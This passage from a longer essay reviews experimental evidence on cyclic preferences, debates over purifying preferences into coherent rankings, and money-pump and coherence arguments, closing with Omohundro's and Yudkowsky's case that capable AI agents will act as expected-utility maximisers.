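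The triangle inequality can also mislead in both directions. Bob's adviser might have a single ranking, A, B, C, but make mistakes 10% of the time with the first two pairs and 30% of the time with the third. He would fail the test even though his preferences are transitive. Conversely, a renter might spend a third of the time in the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, a third in the reverse cycle, and a third with the ranking A, B, C. P(AB) and P(BC) are then ⅔ and P(CA) is ⅓, so the total is 1⅔. This renter passes both tests despite having cyclic preferences two-thirds of the time. Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist who has long studied transitivity, uses both examples to argue that researchers should give up these tests.

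### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Tversky thought that researchers were unlikely to find consistent cycles without a theory to tell them which options to use. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, took theirs from a mathematical puzzle that Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described in 1959. One of their sets has three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

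| Lottery | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

Suppose someone always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay the larger sum. X pays more than Y whenever X pays £15, which happens two times in three. Y pays more than Z whenever Z pays £5, which also happens two times in three. Z pays more than X if Z pays £27 (a chance of 3/9), or if Z pays £5 and X pays £3 (a chance of ⅔ × ⅓, or 2/9), which gives a total chance of 5/9. This person will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

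Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 sets of lotteries like this one, and paid each student according to one of their choices. The students chose from every pair twice, and in between they ranked the three lotteries in each set. Excluding one comparison set, about 26% of the sets of three choices were cyclic, and every student chose in a cycle at least once. For the lotteries in the table, 59% were cyclic in the first round and 60% in the second.

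Most of these cycles ran the opposite way from the prediction. In the first round, 59 students chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, and none chose in the predicted cycle. A mixture of rankings can't easily explain this. If a student draws a new ranking for each choice, the probabilities of these three choices add up to at most 2, so the probability of making all three is at most (⅔)³, or about 30%.

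The half of the students who contradicted themselves less between rounds averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, and the other half averaged 4.6. If slips were causing the cycles, we would expect the more consistent half to have had fewer.

The rankings of all three lotteries provide a further test. A student who puts Y first must also rank it above Z. If the students drew from the same mixture of transitive rankings throughout, they couldn't put Y first more often than they chose it over Z. But they chose Y over Z 35.5% of the time and put Y first 48.5% of the time, so the same mixture can't explain both results. The students might have had one set of rankings when they saw two lotteries and another when they saw three, so this doesn't prove that anyone had a cycle. It does suggest that the friend with the lease shouldn't rely on the renter's choices between pairs of flats to predict which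 of three the renter would choose.

Regret might explain the unexpected direction. Someone comparing the prizes position by position might care more about one large gap than two small ones. They would choose Y over X because £10 is so much better than £3, and Z over Y because £27 is so much better than £10. They could still choose X over Z if the gap between £5 and £15 felt larger than the one between £15 and £27. But this explanation works only if people compared the prizes that way, and the experiment drew each lottery's prize separately, so nothing linked prizes in the same position.

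### Asking the same question twice

Birnbaum's alternative to the older tests is to ask people the same question twice in a short session. He assumes their true preference doesn't change in that time, so if the two answers differ, one must be a slip. If the chance of a slip is *e*, the answers will differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). For example, if someone's answers differ 18% of the time, *e* is 10%.

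Repeated cycles are much more informative than single ones. Suppose someone truly ranks X above Y above Z and slips 10% of the time. To choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X twice in one session, they must slip on the last pair both times and never on the other two. The chance of that is 0.1² × 0.9⁴, or about 0.7%. If someone repeats a cycle much more often than that, slips are a poor explanation. Birnbaum calls this a true-and-error model. It estimates a separate slip rate for each pair and how often people truly have each of the eight possible preference patterns, two of which are cycles. It extends the calculation that Lichtenstein and Slovic used on their students' bets.

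In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) applied the method to the Warwick students' choices. For the lotteries in the table, he estimated that 51% of the students truly preferred Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Two other sets of lotteries also gave convincing evidence of this cycle, with estimates of 34% and 38%. The average estimate over all 11 sets was 18%. The estimates for the predicted cycle average about 11%, but most are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and in several sets nobody repeated that cycle.

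The 51% figure needs some caution, because the model fits that set badly. Between rounds, 33 students moved out of the cycle and 13 moved in, but the two numbers should be about equal if only slips made people change their answers. The students had ranked the lotteries in between, which may have led some to form a ranking and then follow it. Still, 26 of the 100 students repeated the cycle exactly, far more than slips alone would explain.

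In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) examined whether many people have cycles occasionally or a few have them all the time. He tested students on four of these sets in 30 short sessions, with every pair appearing twice per session. Of the 22 students left after he removed two who seemed to be answering at random, seven had significant cyclic patterns at least part of the time, but only one had the same cycle nearly all the time (an estimated 95%). Another chose in a cycle almost every time with two of the sets and had a steady transitive pattern with the other two. Four students had the reverse cycle between 8% and 33% of the time. Across all students and sets, the two cycles together made up about 14% of the true patterns.

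The remaining student of the seven shows how much the older tests can miss. For the first 21 sessions, this student's answers varied and most often favoured the safer lotteries. In the last eight sessions, the student chose in the same cycle every time with all four sets, for a total of 64 cycles. But over the whole experiment, the student chose X over Y 45% of the time in the first set, Y over Z 100% of the time and Z over X 33% of the time. These proportions add up to 1.78, so the student passes the triangle inequality. The student also passes weak stochastic transitivity.

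Changes of preference were more common than cycles. Birnbaum found evidence that 14 of the 22 students changed their true preferences during the experiment. For 21 of the 22, answers tended to differ more when the sessions were further apart. This is a problem for Regenwetter and colleagues' statistics, which assume that each answer is independent of the others. It also weakens the explanation of cycles as a mixture of rankings, because if a renter keeps one ranking for an hour and then changes to another, we will see cycles when we combine answers from different days, but hardly any within the hour.

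Later evidence suggests that cycles are rarer than the results from these 22 students imply. When 220 students chose among the same four sets in two short sessions, the same kind of analysis estimated that only about 3% of patterns were truly cyclic. The shorter experiment may explain some of the difference, because several of the 22 students began to choose in cycles only after many sessions.

### Using the time people take

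Asking people twice still relies on the assumption that their preferences don't change during a session. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use a different kind of evidence, the time people take to choose. People choose more slowly and make more mistakes when they value the options almost equally, so mistakes tend to be slow.

Suppose the renter compares flats A and B 20 times and picks A 12 times. The totals alone are weak evidence of a preference for A. Here are two ways the answers might have come in:

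| Answers given within | First renter | Second renter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | A 4, B 1 | A 1, B 4 |
| 2 seconds | A 9, B 4 | A 6, B 7 |
| Any time | A 12, B 8 | A 12, B 8 |

The first renter picked A more often than B at every time limit, so we can infer with this method that they prefer A. The second renter picked B more often in their quickest answers, so we can't infer which option they prefer.

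Each time the renter compares the flats, they feel a momentary pull towards one of them, which is their true preference plus noise. They pick that flat, and they answer faster when the pull is stronger. If A leads at every time limit, then for any given strength, pulls at least that strong are at least as common towards A as towards B. The average pull must therefore favour A, and because the noise averages out to zero, the average pull is the true preference.

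The method works even if the noise is asymmetric or differs in size between pairs, so it covers someone who makes more mistakes with one pair than another, like Bob's adviser on the second account of him. It also covers a renter whose ranking of flats changes with their mood, because each flat still has an average score, and average scores can't form a cycle. But the method assumes that the noise averages to zero and that a stronger preference always means a faster choice. The second assumption is doubtful for someone who compares features one at a time, since they may take longer just because they had to look at a second feature.

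When the method finds that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this a revealed transitivity violation. They looked for such cycles in two existing experiments with gambles, one by Clintin Davis-Stober and colleagues and the brain-scanning experiment by Kalenscher's team. These are the averages per person:

| | Davis-Stober's experiment | Kalenscher's experiment |
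|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 30 |
| Times each person saw each pair | 48 | 20 |
| Possible cycles in which the method could settle every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those that were truly cyclic | 19% | 14% |
| Share of weak stochastic transitivity violations confirmed as true cycles | 19% | 40% |

The last row gives the share of apparent violations that the method attributes to preference. The other 81% and 60% may be either noise or real violations, because the method couldn't settle at least one of the preferences involved. In Kalenscher's experiment, among cases where the method settled every preference, the share that were cyclic ranged from none to half, depending on the person.

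In the most frequent cycles, people repeatedly gave up a little money for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for much more money, which took them back to where they had started. The renter's $50 rule has the same effect.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this conclusive evidence of intransitive preferences, which seems too strong. Their theorem applies to someone's true choice frequencies and response times, but the experiments provide only a sample of them. In one of their examples, a participant chose a $400 gamble over a $425 one 65% of the time, the $425 one over a $450 one 90% of the time, and the $450 one over the $400 one 60% of the time. The last figure is 12 choices out of 20, and someone with no preference would have about a one in four chance of choosing the $450 gamble at least 12 times. The response times add some information, but they come from the same 20 choices.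 The method handles noise in people's choices well, but it can still give the wrong answer when the sample is small.

### Steady cycles and what people value

Some people have cyclic preferences that slips can't explain. The clearest evidence comes from the students who repeated a cycle dozens of times, and it doesn't depend on elaborate statistics. But such people seem to be a minority, and most of them have cycles only for some options and some of the time. For lotteries designed to produce cycles, the estimated share of patterns that are cyclic averages from about 3% to 18%, and reaches about half for one set of three. The rate is probably lower for more ordinary choices, although the response times suggest it isn't zero.

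This supports the view that the renter's cycle was a slip, at least if we have seen it only once. It fits less well with the idea that people always consult fixed scores and sometimes misread them. Changes in preference may be a bigger problem for that idea than cycles are, since almost two-thirds of Birnbaum's students changed their preferences within two hours, without learning anything new about the lotteries. A renter who thinks of the commute one moment and the light the next would behave like this, and so would one who makes up a preference for each question. We can't easily tell these two renters apart from the experiments.

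What counts as noise also depends on the method. If the renter picks A over B and then B over A ten minutes later, Birnbaum treats one answer as a slip, while Regenwetter and colleagues treat both as correct reports of different rankings. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues average over the two. Each assumption is reasonable, but we can't tell from the answers alone which one is right, much as Armstrong and Mindermann would expect.

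Steadiness also doesn't show that a choice reflects what someone values. Birnbaum included a few questions in which one gamble was at least as good as the other whatever happened, such as a choice between a guaranteed $8 and equal chances of $10, $9 and $8. Two students chose the worse gamble all 60 times. They were among the steadiest people in the experiment, and their other choices were transitive. They probably picked whichever gamble varied less out of habit, and it is hard to believe that they valued having less money.

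Someone can also choose in a steady cycle without having cyclic values. Butler and Pogrebna describe a fund manager who rewards the broker whose portfolio earns the most over the year. If the portfolios work like lotteries X, Y and Z, a broker who wants the reward should pick X against a rival holding Y, Y against a rival holding Z, and Z against a rival holding X. An observer who recorded only the portfolios would see the same cycle however often the choices were repeated. But the broker only wants to win, and which portfolio is most likely to win depends on what the rival holds.

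## Whether correcting people's errors would leave coherent preferences

A renter who repeats the cycle week after week isn't just slipping, but may still be missing facts or reasoning badly. If the inconsistency lies in what they believe about their own values, then giving them the facts and pointing out their errors should leave them with a consistent ranking. Some economists want to base public policy on this idea, and several research teams have tested it by showing people their inconsistencies and letting them change their minds.

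### True preferences plus mistakes

Economists have usually judged a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. This is difficult when preferences depend on details that shouldn't matter. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who already owned a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12. Students who could take either a mug or money valued the mug at only $3.12, although both groups were choosing between the same things to take home. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that this result doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

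The usual response is preference purification, which treats each choice as a true preference plus an error. The economist tries to remove the error and judges policies by the preferences that remain. Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who made this approach popular, count a decision as bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In one of their examples, customers in a cafeteria take more of whatever food is at the front. The director can't avoid influencing them, so Thaler and Sunstein want her to arrange the food to leave customers better off by their own judgment.

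Economists have proposed several ways to recover that judgment from people's choices. Bernheim and Rangel would throw out choices made while people were inattentive or confused, and rank two options only if the remaining choices between them agree. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker imagine a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits the answers to a model of how people usually distort risks and losses, removes the distortions, and picks the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest.

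To use either method, an economist has to know where the error lies. In the example of the $50 rule, each step from flat A to B to C saves $50 a month and adds 10 minutes to the journey to work. If the renter has a fixed price for each minute saved, choosing A over B and B over C implies a price of at least $5, while choosing C over A implies a price of at most $5. Only a price of exactly $5 fits all three choices, and at that price the flats are equally good. Two believable accounts of the renter's error lead to opposite advice. An economist who thinks the renter overlooks small differences in rent will trust the choice of C over A and conclude that C is best. One who thinks a gap of $100 frightens the renter will trust the other two choices and conclude that A is best.

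### A rational agent in a faulty shell

Infante and colleagues raise a deeper objection. They argue that purification makes sense only if we picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent depends on the shell for information, calculation and carrying out decisions, and the shell sometimes fails at these. Purification is then an attempt to work out what the agent inside wanted. They think economists proceed as if people were built this way, though nobody in the debate believes it literally.

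No psychological theory describes an inner agent with coherent preferences. To explain why customers take the food at the front, a psychologist only has to explain how its position affects their attention, and how attention affects the weight they give to taste or health. Calling one way of paying attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation. We also have little reason to expect that slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists call System 2, could act as the inner agent and rank everything by itself. It evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and mostly operates when automatic thinking runs into difficulty.

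Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two suppliers sell the same electricity and a household picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, it has made an error. We can tell which offer is better by comparing prices, regardless of anyone's opinion, but there is no similar standard for choosing between a cake and an apple.

They develop this point with a thought experiment. An ordinary man called Joe goes to the cafeteria and takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front, and would even pay a little extra for it. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, SuperReasoner's choices show what Joe truly prefers. Would SuperReasoner choose the same food wherever the cake stood?

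He would choose the same food however the display was arranged if his reasoning showed that one food was better, since he has the self-control to act on that conclusion. But his reasoning may not show this. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health, but he can't work out from those facts alone how much health to give up for how much enjoyment. He still has Joe's feelings, so he feels drawn to whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues can't find any principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following that feeling. His choices could therefore change with the display even though he never makes a mistake.

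Infante and colleagues say that requiring a truly rational being to rank every pair of options wouldn't help the director. SuperReasoner would have to make up a preference where his reasons ran out, and a preference that an imaginary person made up isn't one that Joe already has.

SuperReasoner has a gap in his ranking rather than a cycle. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who judges options all things considered can't judge A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. So perfect reasoning might well remove the renter's cycle but still leave them with no view about which flat is best. An adviser therefore can't count on getting a ranking by correcting the renter's errors.

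### Joe at the mirror

Hausman, who regards preferences as overall comparative evaluations, gave purification its name and defends a cautious version of it. *On the Econ within* (Hausman 2016) questions the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. He agrees that there is no inner agent but denies that purification needs one. Suppose someone cares about their health in general, knows that sugar is bad for it, and deeply regrets their occasional sugar binges. From these ordinary facts, we can conclude that they would prefer fruit to cake if their reasoning weren't flawed.

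Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in "On the Econ within", responded by describing Joe's reasoning more fully. Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict about keeping their resolutions. When he is hungry and sees the cake, he weighs these considerations and decides to have some. Later, looking at his waistline in the mirror, he weighs them differently and regrets eating it. But if he had brought only enough money for the fruit, he might have regretted missing the cake. Joe's view of which judgment is more truly his own may depend on whether we ask him in the cafeteria or at the mirror.

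Hausman also suggested testing people's preferences in settings that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that researchers have looked for such settings for decades. In experiments on preference reversals, for example, neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method.

The two sides are describing different people. Hausman's binger regrets the cake and never the fruit, so nearly everything else we know about them counts against the cake. Infante and colleagues' Joe has regrets about both. Purification looks reasonable for the binger and arbitrary for Joe, and we can tell which one a person resembles only by looking at their other attitudes.

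### Purification without an inner agent

Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, distinguishes two ideas of rationality. According to the procedural idea, a preference is rational if the person reached it by good reasoning, which raises the question of who did the reasoning. According to the structural idea, which comes mainly from John Broome, people are rational if their attitudes fit together, however they came to have them, even if a friend pointed out the mismatches.

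On Beck's account, a person's purified preferences are the ones they would have if their attitudes met the requirements of structural rationality but otherwise stayed as close as possible to their actual attitudes. Beck compares purifying preferences to tidying a room, not to peeling an onion to find something inside. The binger, for example, intends to stay healthy, believes that this means choosing fruit, and believes that the choice is up to them. Structural rationality then requires them to intend to choose fruit. If they intend to have cake, we can tidy up by changing that one intention.

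But dropping the intention to stay healthy would also remove the inconsistency with a single change, and it would keep the preference for cake. Beck admits that several repairs can be equally close to the person's original preferences and proposes breaking such ties with common knowledge about what is good for people, such as that good health usually benefits them. This makes sense because Beck treats purified preferences as good but fallible evidence of a person's welfare, so other evidence can count too.

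Beck's definition avoids the inner agent, but it doesn't give the renter a hidden ranking. The three ways of removing the cycle are equally close, and each puts a different flat on top. The renter's other attitudes might break the tie. If they firmly believe that entrance halls don't matter, and they took C over A because of C's marble hall, then that is the choice to give up. If none of their other attitudes bears on the flats, we would have to fall back on what suits most tenants, which could be good advice but wouldn't be a discovery about this renter.

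Infante and colleagues would not object to economists who admitted this. They compare it to a model of unemployment in which every worker has one home. Some real people have two homes or none, so the economist has to assign each of them an address more or less arbitrarily, without claiming to have found out where they truly live.

### Savage changes his mind

The best-known case of someone correcting their own preferences involves four gambles based on a problem by Maurice Allais. In each gamble, you draw one of 100 tickets.

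| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because it makes them rich for certain. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because a 10% chance of winning is hardly worse than an 11% chance and the prize is five times larger. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of *x*, and $2,500,000 a utility of *y*. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means that

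*x* > 0.10*y* + 0.89*x*, so 0.11*x* > 0.10*y*.

Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 means that 0.10*y* > 0.11*x*, which is the opposite.

Leonard Savage, whose axioms for rational choice rule out this combination, gave these same answers when he first saw the problem, which stated only the chances and prizes. He then rewrote it as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. For tickets 12 to 100, both gambles in a pair pay the same, so those tickets give no reason to prefer either. For the first 11 tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. Both choices therefore depend on whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. Savage decided he wouldn't, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. He wrote that he seemed to have corrected an error, though he still felt the attraction of his first answers.

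Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they don't think it shows that Savage had preferred gamble 3 all along. He settled a conflict between two choices by consulting a third, in which he had more confidence. Someone else might be most confident in preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3, and so switch from gamble 1 to gamble 2. That person would be as consistent as Savage and could equally claim to have corrected an error.

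It is also hard to say what the error was. Bleichrodt and his co-authors would say that people who choose gambles 1 and 4 misjudge probabilities, because they treat the step from 99% to 100% as larger than the step from 10% to 11%. But these people have just read the probabilities and could repeat them correctly, so they only behave as if they had false beliefs about the odds.

Savage had written the axioms, so he had an unusually strong reason to obey them. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tried his kind of argument on people without that reason, and most stuck to their choices. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, note that the study had only 29 participants and used hypothetical choices, but that Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed the result by modern experimental standards.

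### Giving up the rule or the choice

An experimenter who argues for an axiom may simply be pressuring people. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by letting people revise in either direction. They first showed 110 people, mostly students, a series of rules as diagrams, and asked whether they wanted each rule to make a choice for them or preferred to choose for themselves. Any of these decisions could determine their pay. The rules included six standard axioms, among them transitivity and independence (the axiom that Savage's first answers broke), and the opposite of each. The opposite of transitivity, for example, was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C instead of A, which is the renter's cycle.

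About 85% of people accepted each standard axiom, and about 10% accepted its opposite. Everyone then chose between lotteries that often lead people to break the axioms. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it no less often than those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their choices. People could drop the axiom, change their choices, do both or do nothing.

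| Rule | Conflicts | Did nothing | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 23% | 50% | 0% | 27% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |

For transitivity, this is good evidence that many people regard their own cycles as mistakes. Nobody rearranged their choices to fit the opposite rule, so they weren't just obeying whatever rule they were shown.

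The evidence for independence is much weaker. When Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part online with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% too. Those who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. We would expect the reverse if people were using better reasoning to uncover what they really wanted. One participant changed every choice that broke the axiom to match it, and said those choices had been the most troubling to make. This participant seems to have welcomed help with close decisions.

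In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data so that people with many conflicts didn't count for more than others. People were significantly more willing to revise towards an axiom than towards its opposite for only two of the six axioms. These were transitivity and the rule that if you pick A from A, B and C, you should also pick A when only A and B are available. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second, with smaller effects.

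### People who keep their cycles

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the absurd opposites had made the standard axioms look better than they would alone. They left them out, called the rules "choice assistants", and showed people all their choices related to an axiom together, whether or not there was a conflict. They also used lotteries that give people a reason to choose in a cycle. In this set, a single draw determines what every lottery pays:

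| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Q | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| R | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates to see what they missed may choose Q over P to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14. They may also choose R over Q to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and P over R to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. In an earlier experiment with prizes half as large, 21 of 100 people made this cycle of choices.

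Of the 237 students in the main experiment, 30 made cyclic choices, ended up rejecting transitivity, and still had at least one cycle after a chance to revise. Only 11 accepted transitivity and removed their cycles. Herweg and colleagues call the first group's violations intentional and the second group's mistaken, so 73% of the clear cases were intentional. Across all four axioms they tested, the figure was about 70%.

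These students are the closest example so far of people thinking about a cycle and deciding to keep it, which the LessWrong debate about hidden consistency never produced. But some of the 30 may not qualify, because a student who rejected the axiom at the start and then changed nothing counts as intentional, and so would one who was bored. Among students who had accepted transitivity at first, a little under half of the clear cases were intentional. That is still far more than in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, where people almost never gave up transitivity to keep their choices. The layout of the lotteries doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Herweg and colleagues got similar results for transitivity from 112 other students who saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format.

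### Reconsidering retirement plans

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, each presented in seven formats, such as a decision tree or a simple list of probabilities. When a student answered differently in two formats, the program showed both answers and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. When a student's choices formed a cycle, the program let the student rank the options or decline to. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the whole process.

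Among students who came back, cycles fell from 38.1% of the possible cases at the start to 5.3% at the end, and inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. Students revised about 46% of their inconsistent answers. As a check on whether they would change any answer when asked, the program also questioned them about answers that were already consistent, and they revised only 1.9% of those.

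The fall in cycles is partly automatic, because anyone who agrees to rank three options has to give a transitive answer. The 1.9% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a student who guessed that the researchers wanted consistency would also have left consistent answers alone.

There is better evidence that the students weren't simply being obliging. One principle was that people should make the same choice whether or not they can see what might have happened earlier but didn't. The students broke this principle about as often at the end as at the start, despite the same prompting that led them to revise elsewhere. So they seem to have judged each inconsistency on its merits, and in this case thought that what might have happened was a good reason to choose differently.

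### The same patterns without any risk

Another way to identify mistakes is to see whether people behave the same way in a task that has a right answer. People tend to pay more than the average payout for a small chance of a prize and less than the average payout for a large one. Economists usually attribute this to how people feel about risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, compared lotteries with "mirrors", payments that looked like lotteries but involved no risk. For example, the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 pays 10% of $25 for certain. The mirror is worth exactly $2.50, so anyone who values it at $4 has miscalculated.

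Participants showed the usual patterns with the mirrors too, often just as strongly, and those who showed them with mirrors tended to show them with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what economists take for attitudes to risk is error caused by complexity. If that is right, purifying people's preferences of these errors would change their risky choices a good deal.

In a comment on the article, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. The match between lotteries and mirrors came from the 75% of participants who got at least one question about the instructions wrong. These people picked plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. If they didn't realise that the mirrors carried no risk, their answers can't show that risk is irrelevant.

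The comment seriously weakens Oprea's conclusion. Even without the comment, the same pattern could have two causes. Someone might overvalue a mirror because multiplying is tedious, and overvalue a long shot because they like to hope. But misunderstanding is common enough that anyone who finds an inconsistency should check what people thought the question was. For the renter, this could just mean asking them to work out what each flat costs in a year.

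### Finding a value or making one

When someone revises cyclic preferences among flats into a ranking, they may have discovered which flat they valued most. Or they may have had no favourite, disliked looking inconsistent, and picked whichever change came to mind. Counting how many people become consistent can't distinguish these explanations, because people would become consistent in either case.

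A more informative test would be whether people reach the same ranking by different routes. Suppose an adviser shows the renter the cycle twice, several months apart, starting with the rents the first time and the journeys to work the second. Each time, the renter gives up one of the three choices. A renter with no favourite who picks at random will end up with the same flat on top one time in three. A renter with a hidden ranking should do so much more often. If the starting point determines the result, so that starting with rent leads to C and starting with commuting leads to A, the two results will agree less than a third of the time.

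The renter might remember the first answer and repeat it, and we can't give one person two different histories, so the adviser could also recruit many people with the same cycle and randomly assign each one a route. If people are discovering their values, about the same share of each group should end up with flat A. But the routes would have to push people in different directions. Savage's table of tickets draws attention to what two gambles have in common, and people who all reason from it may agree because of the table.

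It isn't enough for the new ranking to last, because the choice blindness experiments showed that even a preference acquired by accident can persist. It would be more telling if the ranking predicted something the adviser hadn't influenced, such as how content the renter is after a year in the flat.

Benjamin and colleagues came close to running the test by routes, since they shuffled the order of the formats and brought students back weeks later to start afresh. We would want to compare the rankings each student reached on the two visits, but most students saw different sums of money the second time. The experiments on transitivity allow a rough comparison between groups. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants mostly gave up their cycles, while many of Herweg and colleagues' students gave up the axiom. The lotteries and the students were different, so this doesn't prove that the procedure caused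 the difference in results. But we would expect such a difference if people often settle the conflict in whichever way the procedure makes easier, and anyone who claims that reflection uncovers people's real preferences would have to explain it.

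## What coherence arguments about AI agents show about values

People don't always give up a cycle in their preferences after thinking about it, but they might if it loses them money. Some AI researchers expect capable AI agents to end up with coherent preferences because agents with incoherent preferences waste resources or let others exploit them. These coherence arguments are predictions about how agents will behave, and they leave open whether an agent that becomes coherent under this pressure had coherent values all along.

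### Paying to end up in the same flat

Suppose the renter has a lease on flat C and would pay a little more than 1 to swap it for any flat they prefer. Someone offers them three swaps for 1 each.

| Swap | Preference behind it | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| C for B | B over C | 1 |
| B for A | A over B | 2 |
| A for C | C over A | 3 |

The renter is back in flat C and 3 poorer, although they welcomed every swap. This is a money pump, and the seller can run it again. The renter followed a dominated strategy, meaning another strategy (keeping flat C) would have been better in some way they care about and worse in none. Whichever flat is best, the objection only requires that the renter prefer flat C with the money to flat C without it.

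A renter who knows which offers are coming can lose less. They can predict that if they take the second swap, which gets them A, they will then swap A for C and end up in C, 3 poorer. They would rather keep B, having paid 1. So if the offers end when they refuse one, they should take the first swap and refuse the second.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson replies that a cleverer scheme can also exploit people who look ahead. In a version for the flats, a landlord owns all three and explains the procedure in advance. The renter can have A now for a fee of 1. If they decline, they can have B with no fee. If they decline B as well, they can choose between C and A, again with no fee.

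The renter works backwards from the last choice, between C and A, where they would take C. Declining B would therefore get them C, and they prefer B. Declining A at the start would therefore get them B, and they prefer A even with the fee. So they pay 1 for a flat they could have had for nothing by declining twice and then taking A. Foresight alone does not prevent this, because to avoid the fee they would also have to stick to a plan to choose A over C, against their own preference.

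### From a theorem to a prediction about AI

The prediction about AI goes beyond cycles, to a utility function that also covers risky choices. It draws on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from the 1940s, which came up in the LessWrong debate about hidden consistency. The theorem concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Two of its four axioms are completeness and transitivity, applied here to lotteries. The other two, with X ≻ Y meaning that the agent prefers X to Y, are:

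- **Independence:** if X ≻ Y, then for any Z and any probability *p* above 0 and below 1, *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z.
- **Continuity:** if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number *u* so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of *u* weighted by the probabilities.

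These numbers contain more information than a ranking. Suppose someone ranks the flats A, B, C, and we set *u*(A) = 1 and *u*(C) = 0. If they are indifferent between B and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then *u*(B) = 0.7. We can predict that they will take B over an even chance of A or C. We could double all the numbers or add a million to each without changing any prediction, so it makes no sense to ask how much utility a person has in total.

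The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied the theorem to machines. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he reasoned that an agent which doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility is open to exploitation, so it can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. A system that could find such weaknesses in itself would have a reason to remove them.

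Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one example, Robert, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget, wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves a hundred. If he funds one option after turning down another that would have saved lives for less money each, he could move the money and save more people. To avoid this, he has to spend as though a life had a consistent price in dollars (leaving aside options too big for his remaining budget).

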